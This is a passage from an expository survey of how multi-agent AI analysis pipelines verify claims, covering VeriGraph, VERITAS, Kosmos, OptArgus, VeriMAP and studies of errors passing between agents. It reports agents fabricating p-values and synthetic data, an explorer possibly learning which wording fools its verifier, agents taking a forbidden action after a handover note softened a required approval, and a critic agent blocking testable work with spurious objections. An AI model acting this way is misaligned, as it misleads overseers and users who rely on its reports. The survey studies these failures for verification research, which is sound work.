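A checker that starts from a finished text has to reconstruct where each claim came from. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the agent to record each claim's origin as it works. The agent analyses tables by writing Python code, and it can submit a statement as its answer only if it created the statement with one of two commands.

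The command "bind" makes a claim from data. The agent writes a sentence with a gap and names the variable whose value belongs there. The program inserts the value and rejects any sentence without a gap. The command "infer" makes a claim from earlier claims. The agent lists the premises, the conclusion and a short justification, and the program rejects any premise that is not an existing claim. Once the agent submits its final claims, a reviewer can trace each one back through its premises to the code and the original data.

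In one example, the agent decides which of three warehouses to restock first. Warehouse A holds 120 units, ships 30 a day and waits six days for a delivery. The code calculates that its stock will last four days, leaving it without stock for two days before the delivery arrives. The agent binds the four days, the two-day shortfall and a comparison with the other warehouses, which have no shortfall. It then infers that A should come first. Anyone who doubts this advice can check the specific calculation, sentence or inference that looks wrong.

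Jin and colleagues trained a small open model, with eight billion parameters, to work this way. Across four data-analysis benchmarks it had an overall score of 73.7, about the same as the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 with an ordinary Python tool (73.2). The researchers also measured a Grounding Rate, the share of atomic claims in the final answers that the agent's recorded evidence supports:

$$\text{Grounding Rate} = \frac{\text{supported atomic claims}}{\text{all atomic claims in the answers}}$$

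VeriGraph reached 87.6%, while the best ordinary agent, which used GPT-5.4, reached 78.5%. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the judge looked at different evidence. For the ordinary agents, it looked at the full log of reasoning, code and results. For VeriGraph, it looked at the claims the agent had bound and inferred, so a badly worded bound claim could count as support for the answer built on it. The instructions for splitting the answers also include removing "hedging text", which could turn "may" into "is" before the claim reaches the judge.

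The program checks that a bound claim contains a real value, but not that the surrounding sentence describes that value correctly. A sample report in the paper, on 138,236 card payments, appears to contain such a mistake. In one bound claim, fee rates range from 10% to 99%, with a mean of 54.3%. The numbers come from a real column, but a 99% fee on a card payment is implausible. Most likely, the column uses another unit and the agent added the percent sign.

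The "infer" step is weaker still. In the same report, the agent infers that fraud disputes are concentrated in three groups of payments: those with authorisation code G (42.28% of which led to a dispute), those made by credit card (10.65%), and one merchant's payments through one card scheme (10%). It justifies this by saying that the three findings "independently" identify risky channels. Code G covers 25,463 payments, so about 10,770 of them were disputed, which matches the total number of disputes implied by the overall rate of 7.79%. Practically every dispute in the data therefore involved code G, and the report also gives a dispute rate of zero for payments without a credit card. The three findings describe largely the same disputes, so they cannot be independent. The inference claims too much, even though each premise can be correct and traceable.

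Jin and colleagues addressed this in training. A separate language model judged every inference, and the agent gained a point if the conclusion followed from the premises and lost half a point if it did not. The judge's instructions rule out speculative causal interpretations. Training that rewarded only good final answers lowered the Grounding Rate from 85.3% to 76.5%, whereas training that also rewarded working code and valid inferences raised it to 87.6%. However, a model still decides whether an inference counts as valid. Two judge models mostly agreed on a sample of 50 inferences, but this does not show how often they were right.

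### A verifier with access to the data

*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026), a system from the technology group G42, explores a collection of documents without waiting for a user's question. It uses separate agents to propose findings and to check them. The explorer takes a hypothesis, searches documents, databases and the web, and submits a finding. The verifier runs its own searches of the same sources before scoring the finding. If the score is too low, the explorer receives the criticism and tries again. Only findings that pass go into a report.

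The verifier can therefore check whether anyone measured trust, which the web-page reviewer could not. It needs this access because the hypotheses are often ambitious. In one example, the system looked at three documents from 2018 that had little else in common: a resolution on diabetes, a policy on antimicrobial resistance and a set of figures on resistant infections. It proposed that poor access to insulin had contributed to the rise in resistance, because people with badly controlled diabetes get more infections and take more antibiotics. This is a legitimate hypothesis, but to accept it as a finding, the verifier would need evidence for each causal step, not just confirmation of what the three documents contain.

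Each time the explorer tries again, the verifier has another chance to pass an unsupported finding. Suppose the verifier wrongly passes 10% of unsupported findings, and the explorer submits one five times. If the verifier's errors were independent, the chance that the finding would pass at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Useful criticism should lower this chance by making the explorer drop or weaken the claim, but the chance would rise if the explorer only learned which wording the verifier accepts.

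Because of the order of the steps, the report can also include explanations that the verifier never saw. The verifier sees a short finding, and a report generator then expands it into a full text using the explorer's complete record. Nomad scores the finished report for reliability, but this happens after verification and does not send the finding back to the explorer.

### Accuracy by kind of claim

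Kosmos is a research pipeline from Edison Scientific. Its data-analysis and literature-search agents share results for up to 12 hours and then produce several scientific reports. To measure its accuracy, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them by whether they came from data analysis, the literature, or an interpretation combining the two. Expert scientists marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result.

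The paper gives the results as percentages. The counts in the table are the ones that fit them.

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

With only 19 interpretations, the 95% interval for their accuracy is about 36% to 77%. If the statements were independent, the accuracy gap between interpretation and data analysis would still be unlikely to arise by chance. But they come from only three reports, so one report with a bad central idea could account for several of the failures.

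The experts did not see the code or papers behind the statements. This kept them from simply accepting Kosmos's reasoning, but it also meant that they judged whether each statement was true, not whether the evidence supported it. A true but unsupported statement would count as accurate, so the share of interpretations that went beyond the evidence may be higher than the 42% that the experts refuted.

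Mitchener and colleagues report that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims and to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. This can happen even when the numbers are correct. For example, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, instead of making new ones. It ruled out new production because the amounts of the products were not strongly correlated with the amounts of the raw materials. But the data recorded amounts at a single point in time, not rates of production, so they could not settle the question, and a checker that only recomputed the correlations would have missed this.

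Reproducing a statement also does not show that the analysis behind it was worth doing. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation did not measure whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to yield new or interesting insights. They also found that Kosmos tends to invent unusual measures, which are often statistically sound but hard to interpret. An expert can recompute such a measure exactly and still not know what conclusion it supports.

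### Doubtful claims and total scores

None of these evaluations keeps all four verdicts in its final score. They reduce them to two, and they treat doubtful claims differently:

| Evaluation | Evidence scope | Treatment of doubtful claims |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHalluBench | Cited documents, then all retrieved ones | The judge counts them as supported |
| VeriGraph's Grounding Rate | The agent's own recorded evidence | The judge counts them as unsupported |
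| FECT | One conversation | The researchers remove them |
| Kosmos | The expert's own analysis or literature search | The researchers clarify unclear statements and ask the expert again |

The way doubtful claims are counted can change a report's score considerably. Suppose that of 100 claims, 70 are clearly supported, 10 are clearly contradicted and 20 are doubtful. The report's accuracy is 90% if doubtful claims count as correct, 70% if they count as errors and 87.5% if they are excluded. The difference matters most for analytical claims, because more of them are doubtful. DeepHalluBench merges "refuted" with "not enough information" because people draw the line between them so subjectively. Merging them is understandable, but it hides whether an agent is getting facts wrong or going beyond them.

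A total also depends on how many easy claims the text contains. The web-page report scores two out of five, or 40%. If the extraction agent had also listed the four counts as separate statements, the score would be six out of nine, or 67%, even though the same three conclusions would still be unsupported. An extreme case is a version of VeriGraph that Jin and colleagues had trained on single steps but not on complete analyses. Its Grounding Rate was 95.0%, meaning nearly everything it stated had support, but it rarely answered the question. It scored 6.2 on a benchmark of questions about tables, where the full version scored 73.6.

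Reporting figures and conclusions separately, as the Kosmos evaluation does, avoids at least the first of these problems. In the web-page report, both statements of figures hold, but none of the three conclusions do.

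## How are claims flagged against the logic of the task?

A claim can match its evidence and still be wrong to report. If the company in the web-page example wants to know whether the new page causes more purchases, a correct comparison of two purchase rates doesn't answer the question. A checker can catch such breaches of task logic only if it has the task's rules in a form that a program or a model can apply.

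### Turning the task into checks

Suppose the company's brief for the web-page report contains these rules:

| Part of the task logic | Rule in the brief | How to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the new page increase purchases, and if so, why? | A model judges whether the claim helps to answer it |
| Permitted inputs | The four counts | A program compares the claim's listed inputs with the brief |
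| Remit | Extraction reports rates, calculation derives figures, interpretation answers the question, writing adds no claims | A model names the kind of claim, and a program looks up whether its author may make it |
| Units and arithmetic | Buyers cannot outnumber visitors; percentages are not percentage points | A program recalculates |
| Domain rule | A visitor who buys twice is one buyer | A program, if the data identify visitors |
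| Standard of proof | A causal claim needs random assignment and a gap that chance would produce in fewer than one test in twenty | A program runs the test, and a model looks for a record of the assignment |
| Abstention | If the evidence falls short of the standard, the answer is "cannot be determined" | Follows from the other checks |

A deterministic check, such as a recalculation, gives the same result every time for the same input. Many rules combine such a check with a judgement. For example, a program can compute whether a difference in purchases is larger than chance would explain, but "the new page increases purchases" must first be classified as a causal claim. If a model fails to classify it that way, the statistical test is never run on the claim.

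A pipeline can enforce part of an agent's role before the agent writes anything. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gives each role a fixed output format and a fixed set of tools. An output in the wrong format gets one retry and then counts as a failure. A crashed check also counts as a failure, which matters because it may return an empty list of problems, just like a check that finds no problems. However, a fixed format can't stop an agent from writing an unsupported sentence in a text field.

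Models need an explicit rule for when to abstain because they tend to attempt tasks they should decline. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentAbstain* that 17 models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks they should complete, but in only 59% of those they should decline.

### The flagging procedure

The procedure below applies the brief to one claim at a time. The comments mark which steps a program can do and which need a model's judgement.

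```
flag(claim, author, brief, evidence):
    kind = classify(claim)                               # model
    if kind not in brief.remit[author]:                  # program
        add OUTSIDE REMIT
    if claim does not help to answer brief.question      # model
       or claim uses an input not in brief.inputs        # program
       or claim breaks a unit, arithmetic or domain rule:  # program
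        add BREACH
    for each premise that the claim needs:               # brief, then model
        if the evidence fails the premise: add BREACH    # program if numerical
        if the evidence is silent: add MISSING PREMISE   # model
    if claim offers an answer to brief.question
       and a premise has failed or is missing
       and no permitted input could supply it:           # model
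        add ABSTENTION REQUIRED
```

The five statements give these results:

| Statement | Flags | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "purchases rose from 10% to 12%" | None | |
| "a 20% relative rise" | None | |
| "the new page increases purchases" | Breach, missing premise, abstention required | The gap fails the significance test, and the counts don't show how visitors came to see each page |
| "because customers trust the new design" | Missing premise, abstention required | It relies on the causal claim, and the counts contain nothing about trust |
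| "it should be introduced abroad" | Outside remit, breach, missing premise | The writing agent may not add claims, the brief doesn't ask about other countries, and there are no foreign data |

The flags lead to different repairs. The company asked about the effect and the reason for it, so the writing agent should state in the report that this test cannot determine either. The company didn't ask about expansion, so the agent can delete that advice.

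### Comparing verdicts with the system's own statistics

*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) applies a fixed standard of proof to a whole pipeline. The pipeline tests hypotheses about heart and brain scans, for example that hearts enlarged by dilated cardiomyopathy pump out a smaller share of their blood per beat than healthy hearts. Agents in the roles of lead researcher, imaging specialist and statistician plan the analysis. Software outlines the heart chambers on the scans, and an agent writes and runs the statistical code. The agents then discuss the results and answer yes, no or inconclusive.

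A separate program labels the same statistics, and the agents never see the label. It bases the label on the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.

- **Supported:** p is below 0.05 and the effect has the predicted direction.
- **Refuted:** p is below 0.05 and the effect has the opposite direction, or p is at least 0.05 and the study's power is at least 80%.
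- **Underpowered:** p is at least 0.05 and the power is below 80%.
- **Invalid:** the data cannot test the hypothesis, or the analysis failed.

Power is the probability that a study of this size would give a significant result if the true effect were the smallest one worth detecting. If the web-page company cared about a difference of two percentage points, its test would have a power of about 15%, and the claim "the new page increases purchases" would be labelled "underpowered". If it cared only about differences of seven points or more, the claim would be labelled "refuted" on the same counts. The label therefore depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, which someone has to choose in advance. Across the 64 hypotheses in the VERITAS benchmark, going from the strictest setting to the loosest raises the number of refuted hypotheses from 14 to 23 and lowers the number of underpowered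 ones from 13 to 4, while the 32 supported hypotheses stay the same.

"Refuted" is also too strong a word for some of these results. A study with 30 patients per group has 86% power to detect a smallest effect of interest of 0.8 standard deviations. If the measured difference were 0.5 standard deviations, the p-value would be about 0.06, and the program would label the hypothesis refuted. But the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0 to 1.0, which includes the effect of interest. Equivalence testing, which Stoffl and colleagues cite as a precursor, avoids this problem by testing whether the data rule out that effect.

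The researchers use four measures to find conclusions or analyses that the data don't justify:

- The overclaim rate is the share of "yes" verdicts whose label is not "supported".
- Hallucinated significance is a "yes" verdict when p is at least 0.05 or missing.
- A synthetic-data violation occurs when the code generates mock or random data instead of using the real measurements.
- Literal p-value assignment has two descriptions in the paper. The formal definition is code that contains a fixed significance threshold of 0.05, but the discussion describes models that type in p-values instead of computing them.

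The last measure is weak evidence of how often agents made up results, because typing in a p-value is fabrication but writing the threshold into the code is ordinary practice.

The table compares VERITAS with single models that also wrote code. The first four rows use GPT-5.2.

| System | Overclaim | Hallucinated significance | Synthetic data | Literal p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One script, measurements supplied | 34.7% | 11.7% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
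| One script, own measurements | 45.4% | 11.0% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Several attempts | 14.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| One model following VERITAS's phases | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 10.9% |
| VERITAS with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini | 20.0% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 15.0% |
| VERITAS with small open models | 7.2% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 2.4% |

Hallucinated significance nearly disappears when a model can see its results and try again, whether or not it works with other agents. VERITAS with GPT-5.2 overclaims more than the single model that follows the same phases. Stoffl and colleagues attribute this to VERITAS completing more of the difficult analyses, and they warn that the rates come from different sets of runs.

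VERITAS was also slightly more accurate than the best single GPT-5.2 system. Judged by the most common verdict over ten runs, it was right on 81.4% of the 59 testable hypotheses, compared with 76.3% for the GPT-5.2 system, a difference of three hypotheses. The version with small open models reached 71.2%.

Many of the overclaims are probably correct answers without valid statistics behind them. On four of the five hardest hypotheses, the GPT-5.2 version's most common verdict was a correct "yes", while its most common label was "invalid". Single models got up to 92% of the verdicts right on these five hypotheses without producing any correct labels. The medical findings may have been in their training data.

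The correct response to five further hypotheses was to abstain, because the dataset lacked the necessary information, such as blood pressure. The GPT-5.2 version recognised all five in every run, and the small-model version did so in 74% of runs. Nearly all the single models also scored 100%, so this ability didn't depend on having several agents.

### Optimisation models with the right answer to the wrong problem

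An optimisation model states mathematically what to choose, which limits apply, and what to maximise or minimise. Language models can write one from a text description, and evaluations usually check whether it gives the known best value. This check can miss a misstated rule. For example, if a firm must send exactly two trucks and wants to maximise profit, an optimisation model that allows "at most two" gives the correct profit whenever two trucks are the best choice, but on a quiet day its solution may use only one.

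For *OptArgus*, experts in operations research audited 6,292 optimisation models written by 13 language models. Of the 4,788 that gave the correct value, 580 (12%) still misstated the task or its implementation. This share ranged from 1.0% to 31.1% across the language models.

The classification divides 83 types of error into four families. Objective errors (18 types) include minimising what the task says to maximise. Variable errors (18) include allowing half a truck. Constraint errors (31) include the weakened truck rule, and implementation errors (16) include code that leaves out a constraint that is in the written model. If the code correctly implements a wrong formula, the experts count only the error in the formula.

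OptArgus has a coordinating agent and a specialist agent for each family. The coordinator reads the description, formulas and code, chooses which specialists to call, and can ask another specialist for a second opinion. Each specialist returns suspected errors with evidence. Fixed rules then remove duplicates and rank the rest, favouring well-supported, serious and specific findings. If no findings remain, OptArgus reports no errors.

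The researchers compared it with a single agent that used the same language model and list of errors:

| Test | Single agent | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| 484 correct models: no error reported | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| 1,266 models with one planted error: first finding names the right family | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Same models: first finding names the exact type | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| 6,292 models written by language models: F1 for detecting any error | 0.521 | 0.617 |

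OptArgus's biggest improvement over the single agent is the drop in false alarms. The F1 scores are less impressive than they look because about a third of the 6,292 models contained an error, so a detector that flagged every model would score 0.50. The single agent barely beat that, and OptArgus is still far from reliable. The fixed ranking and the specialists' extra instructions also contributed to OptArgus's advantage, so it doesn't come only from having more agents.

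### Checks written with the plan

OptArgus looks for general types of error in finished work. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, which writes checks for each task before the work starts. A planning agent splits the task into subtasks, fixes the name and format of each output, and writes the criteria each output must meet. Some criteria are Python tests, and others are instructions for an LLM judge. A smaller model does each subtask without seeing the overall task. If its output fails any criterion, the model tries again, by default up to a total of three attempts. If they all fail, the planner writes a new plan.

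One task asked for a value of x that never solves the following equation, whatever the value of a:

$$(1+a)x^4 + x^3 - (3a+2)x^2 - 4a = 0$$

The agent proposed 2 and −2. Substituting 2 gives 16 = 0, which is never true, while −2 gives 0 = 0, which is always true. A general-purpose judge accepted both values. VeriMAP's plan passed the necessary context from an earlier step to the final one, where its Python test caught the mistake.

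VeriMAP solved 41.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems with GPT-4.1 as planner and GPT-4o-mini doing the subtasks. The same kind of pipeline with a general-purpose judge solved 29.0%. But GPT-4.1 alone with tools solved 40.8%, so planning and checking mainly made up for using a weaker model on the subtasks.

The checks had a greater advantage over the general-purpose judge when the planner could write them as programs. On difficult programming tasks, with an average of 14 Python tests each, VeriMAP passed wrong outputs in 23.0% of cases, compared with 71.6% for the judge. On questions about news articles, where nearly all the criteria were in natural language, the rates were 21.2% for VeriMAP and 18.8% for the judge. Analytical claims often resemble the news questions more than the programming tasks, because it takes judgement to decide whether an explanation follows from the data.

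### Claims that pass every check and are still wrong

A rule can show that a claim is inadmissible, but a claim that passes the rule may still be false. One VERITAS hypothesis was that brain tumours without a mutation in the IDH genes have larger regions that light up under contrast dye. The data strongly support it, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁸. In four runs, the agents adjusted for tumour grade, a measure of how aggressive a tumour is. This raised the p-value to 0.593, and the agents answered "no".

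The agents' verdict matched their statistics, and their analysis matched their plan, but adjusting for tumour grade removed much of the difference that the hypothesis was about. Tumours without the mutation mostly have the highest grade, and high-grade tumours light up the most. Stoffl and colleagues suggest having agents draw a diagram of causes before they choose what to adjust for, which could catch this mistake if the diagram is right.

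Rules can also be incomplete. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took model-written programs that had passed one benchmark's private tests and submitted them to LeetCode, another testing service. It found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones.

One partial remedy is to list the assumptions behind a result. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025), 79.8% of the programs that a verifier accepted were correct. Most of the others worked only under an extra assumption, such as that a certain user account already existed. The verifier's output included these assumptions, so a user could reject the unreasonable ones. A checker for the web-page report could print "assumes that the company assigned visitors at random" beside the causal claim.

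### When one model writes both the plan and the checks

A planner that misreads a task can write the same misreading into its checks. If it takes "does the new page increase purchases?" to mean "is the new page's purchase rate higher?", its check will only compare the two rates, and a higher rate will be enough for the causal claim to pass. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that VeriMAP depends heavily on its planner, and that a weaker planner may write poor checks.

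Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied a similar problem with 1,403 programs, 903 of them wrong. They gave language models a written requirement and a program, without revealing whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification to check it against. A good specification should reject a wrong program, but some were too weak to do so or repeated the program's mistake. More elaborate prompting, including asking the model to work out the expected behaviour before looking at the code, didn't fully solve the problem.

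Writing the checks separately from the work should help. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) generates programs and tests independently and keeps the tests that agree with the programs. This can remove a misreading that appears in only the programs or only the tests, such as a test for behaviour that nobody requested (28% of a sample of invalid tests), but not a misreading that they share.

Random testing relies less on a model's judgement. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), it caught two of seven wrong specifications that an LLM judge had passed. Most causal claims have no equivalent test, but the company can at least set the standard of proof itself before any agent sees the counts.

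### When strict rules reject sound work

In another VERITAS run on the IDH hypothesis, the statistical code was valid, but it listed tumour grade as a predictor, while the plan listed it as a covariate, a variable to adjust for. The format check rejected the results, and the run ended after six attempts. VeriMAP's checks also rejected correct outputs on a set of simpler programming tasks, in 18.6% of cases compared with 0.7% for the general-purpose judge.

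Model-based critics can also be too strict. When Stoffl and colleagues extended a critic agent's role from the coding stages to planning and interpretation, the small-model version's label accuracy fell from 63.4% to 53.2%. The critic raised spurious objections that led the lead researcher to declare testable hypotheses untestable, and it pushed for unnecessary adjustments.

An expert's conclusion may also rest on knowledge outside the evidence scope, such as how the company assigns visitors to pages. A flag should therefore send a claim back for review instead of deleting it. An analyst can then add the assignment record to the evidence. This removes the missing-premise flag from the causal claim, but the claim still fails the significance test.

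## What happens to an unsupported claim as it passes from agent to agent?

A chain of agents starts to lose the evidence needed to check a claim at the first handover. In the web-page example, the extraction agent passes on "purchases rose from 10% to 12%" but not the number of visitors, so no later agent can tell whether chance is a plausible explanation for the gap. Chance easily explains it with 400 visitors per page, but is a very poor explanation with 40,000, when the gap would be about nine times its standard error.

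The calculation agent's "20% relative rise" would also describe a rise from 50% to 60%. The writing agent works the figures and the remark about trust into smooth paragraphs, and the reviewer's approval doesn't show that the reviewer had only those paragraphs to check. Anyone could have checked the original figures against four counts, but nobody can recover those counts from the approved text.

### What drops out first

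Some kinds of information survive retelling much better than others. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article along a chain of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated the experiment 100 times. Each call received only the previous text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. The article described a city's plan to renovate three libraries, and the researchers tracked 26 details in it, including names, amounts, quotations and hedges.

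On average, 8.8 of the 26 details remained at the end, in a text of about 50 words. The city's name survived in every run, and the cost and other quantities mostly did too. Percentages and quotations had half-lives of one to three steps. Hedges such as "likely to increase" and claims attributed to a speaker had a half-life of one step. No real pipeline has 100 agents, but at that rate a chain of four would also lose most of its hedges. The exact rates may not apply to other texts, because this article contained only two hedges and three attributed claims.

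Retelling can also make a text less confident. In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, all ten had a similar, moderately confident tone, so a reader could no longer tell from the tone whether the original had presented a finding or a guess. Readers rated the relayed texts as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

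A warning can stay in the text but no longer read as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied office tasks in which a reviewing agent correctly notices that a required approval is missing. In one example, the handover note still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality to complete later, and the next agent tries to send the document anyway. When the note stated the restriction explicitly, no agent broke it. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the notes no longer presented the approval as mandatory, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases.

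The researchers designed many of these handovers to put pressure on the restriction, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. But even a light summary weakened the restriction in 25% of cases. No agent then took the forbidden action, so an evaluation based only on outcomes would have missed the weakening. Flags from a task-logic check could be weakened in the same way. "Cannot be determined without the assignment record" might reach the writing agent as "the assignment record would be useful", and the causal claim would stay in the report.

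### Following planted errors through a financial pipeline

Singh and Pawar show how a claim changes form with an example about Boeing's production costs. The researcher agent reports $71.2 billion, although the correct figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase over the previous year. The writer attributes "significant cost headwinds" to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer praises the reasoning as sound. An 8.3% increase implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. With the correct figure, the analyst would have reported a fall of about 4%, and the writer would have had no increase to attribute to supply chain disruptions.

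The experiment used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of questions with known answers about company filings. After the researcher agent extracted the figures, a program planted 346 errors, changing money amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. All four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

Two detectors then examined each agent's text. One was GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the correct figures, so it could judge only whether a claim looked suspicious. The other was a program that compared numbers with the known answers, the evidence from the filings and the researcher agent's output from before the changes. No real pipeline would have that earlier output.

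| Text examined | GPT-4o judge | Comparison program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both detectors missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final report. The largest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into ratios and growth rates. The reviewer's editing made little difference.

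Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline destroys the information needed to verify the original claim. This is true for an agent that sees only the latest text, but a checker with the correct figures still found two thirds of the errors in the final report. Some of the errors it missed may no longer have been in the text. In a second experiment with the same kind of planted errors but a different model, only 65.9% of the wrong figures still appeared in the writer's text without any checking. A detector can't flag a figure that is missing from the text, and doesn't need to unless a conclusion based on that figure remains.

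A report can keep the conclusion "Boeing faced significant cost headwinds" after dropping the cost figure it was based on. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers this case by defining an agent as having adopted a false claim if its conclusion would fail without that claim, even if the agent never repeats it. The detection rates in the financial pipeline don't distinguish omissions that leave such a conclusion in place from harmless ones.

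A better judge catches more errors, but not all of them. Singh and Pawar had four other models look for errors in the researcher's text, where they are easiest to find. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5. Every model detected wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts, probably because a figure for a large company's costs can be 20% too high and still look plausible. A judge can catch an error like that only if it has the filing or has memorized it.

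### Boundary checks and the power to correct

A boundary check examines an agent's output before the next agent receives it. *SafeFinAgent*, a design for financial agents, similarly puts checks on the messages between agents instead of only on the system's input and output. Singh and Pawar's boundary check is a program that compares numbers with reference values, marks the wrong ones and tells the next agent to use the corrected figures. They tested it in a pipeline running on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

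| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without a surviving error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They attribute the gap between 58.4% and 16.2% to timing, and say that only the placement of the check differed. But the end check ran after the last agent and could only flag errors, so even a perfect one would have left every error in the report, and the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is presumably random variation between runs. The experiment therefore compares checks that can lead to corrections with a check that can't. A fairer test would send the end check's findings back to the writer for one revision. Early checks might still do better, because a wrong figure caught early never enters a calculation, but this experiment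 can't show by how much.

The quality score has a similar problem. Singh and Pawar attribute the drop from 4.44 to 3.93 mainly to gaps in the text. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check flagged an error, the next agent removed the figure without putting in the right one. Only one of the 266 was a false alarm. The score measures internal consistency without access to the correct figures, so a coherent report built on a false number can score higher than an accurate one with a gap. The score also varies a lot. The pipelines with no check and with an end check should have produced equally good text, yet their scores differ by 0.28, which is more than the 0.23-point drop from no check to boundary checks.

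### Why three checks caught little more than one

Singh and Pawar also model how errors escape. They call the share that a check fails to flag its escape rate, and multiply the rates of the three boundary checks:

$$P(\text{escape}) = 0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106$$

The model predicts that 10.6% of errors will get past all three checks, but 23.1% did. The first check alone caught 75.4% of errors, and all three together caught only 76.9%.

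Multiplying the rates assumes that the checks miss errors independently. If they did, the second and third checks should have caught about 48 of the 85 errors that the first one missed, but they caught five. All three checks were the same program, so an error that got past one was very likely to get past the others.

Singh and Pawar compare the prediction with a different figure, the 16.2% of errors that survived in the final report. They attribute the gap to rounding, unit conversion and format changes, which can prevent the program from matching a number. But the same program measured the escape rates, so those rates already include such misses. Formatting problems may well explain why the same errors repeatedly escaped detection, but if so, the checks aren't independent and the rates can't simply be multiplied. The 16.2% is lower than the 23.1% because at least 24 of the errors that no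 check had flagged were absent from the final report anyway.

The escape rates are also hard to interpret because, judging by their confidence intervals, they are shares of all 346 errors, including those no longer in the text. The last column below is the share flagged divided by the share still present.

| Text checked | Errors still present | Errors flagged | Flagged among those present |
|---|---|---|---|
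| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

Singh and Pawar interpret the rise in the escape rate from 24.6% to 89.3% as evidence that errors become almost irreversible. Much of that rise occurred because fewer errors were left to catch. The remaining errors were harder for the program to detect in the writer's text, but it was nearly as good at detecting errors in the analyst's calculations as in the raw figures.

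Flagging an error also doesn't remove it. The first check flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% were still in the analyst's text. Most of them disappeared only after the second check, which largely flagged the same errors again. Singh and Pawar recommend investing in the first check before the others. That may be good advice, but they didn't test a pipeline with only the first check, and many of the errors may have been removed because they were flagged twice.

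### A chain in which hallucinations became rarer

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, report an apparently opposite result. They asked chains of two or three agents about ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, and wrote an updated answer. Over the 250 three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

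The hallucination score combines each claim's similarity to a set of reference facts with an LLM judge's estimate and averages the result over all claims in the answer, so it is not the share of false claims. An average like this can improve even if no agent corrects a claim. If four of an answer's ten claims are unsupported and the next agent deletes two of them, the unsupported share falls from 40% to 25%.

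Jamshidi and colleagues also matched claims between successive answers. Agents corrected 35.2% of the claims, weakened hallucinations in 19.4%, left hallucinations unchanged in 21.3% and made them worse in 7.3%. They deleted another 11.4% and "overcorrected" 3.8%, distorting or removing something that had been right. A single model with retrieved documents had a worse hallucination score than the three-agent chain (0.352) but better factual accuracy (0.815), so which system looks better depends on the measure.

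In the main experiment, each model's average score exactly matches the average for one position, which suggests that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. So the fall could also partly reflect Llama 3's lower scores. In a separate comparison of all six possible orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it wrote first and 0.33 to 0.34 when it revised the other models' answers. Revision therefore seems to account for somewhat more than half of the fall, and the change of model for the rest.

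The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| | Singh and Pawar | Jamshidi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Wrong figures planted by a program | Whatever the models got wrong |
| Later agents see | The previous agent's text | The question and all earlier answers |
| Later agents' task | Calculate, write and review | Update the answer |
| Result measured | The fate of 346 particular errors | The average score of all claims in a text |

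The kind of error probably matters most. A model can often correct a mistake about photosynthesis from general knowledge, but it is much less likely to know what a particular company spent in a particular year. The agents' roles add to this difference. An agent asked to update an answer has reason to question it, while an analyst told to calculate from the figures it receives has no reason to question them.

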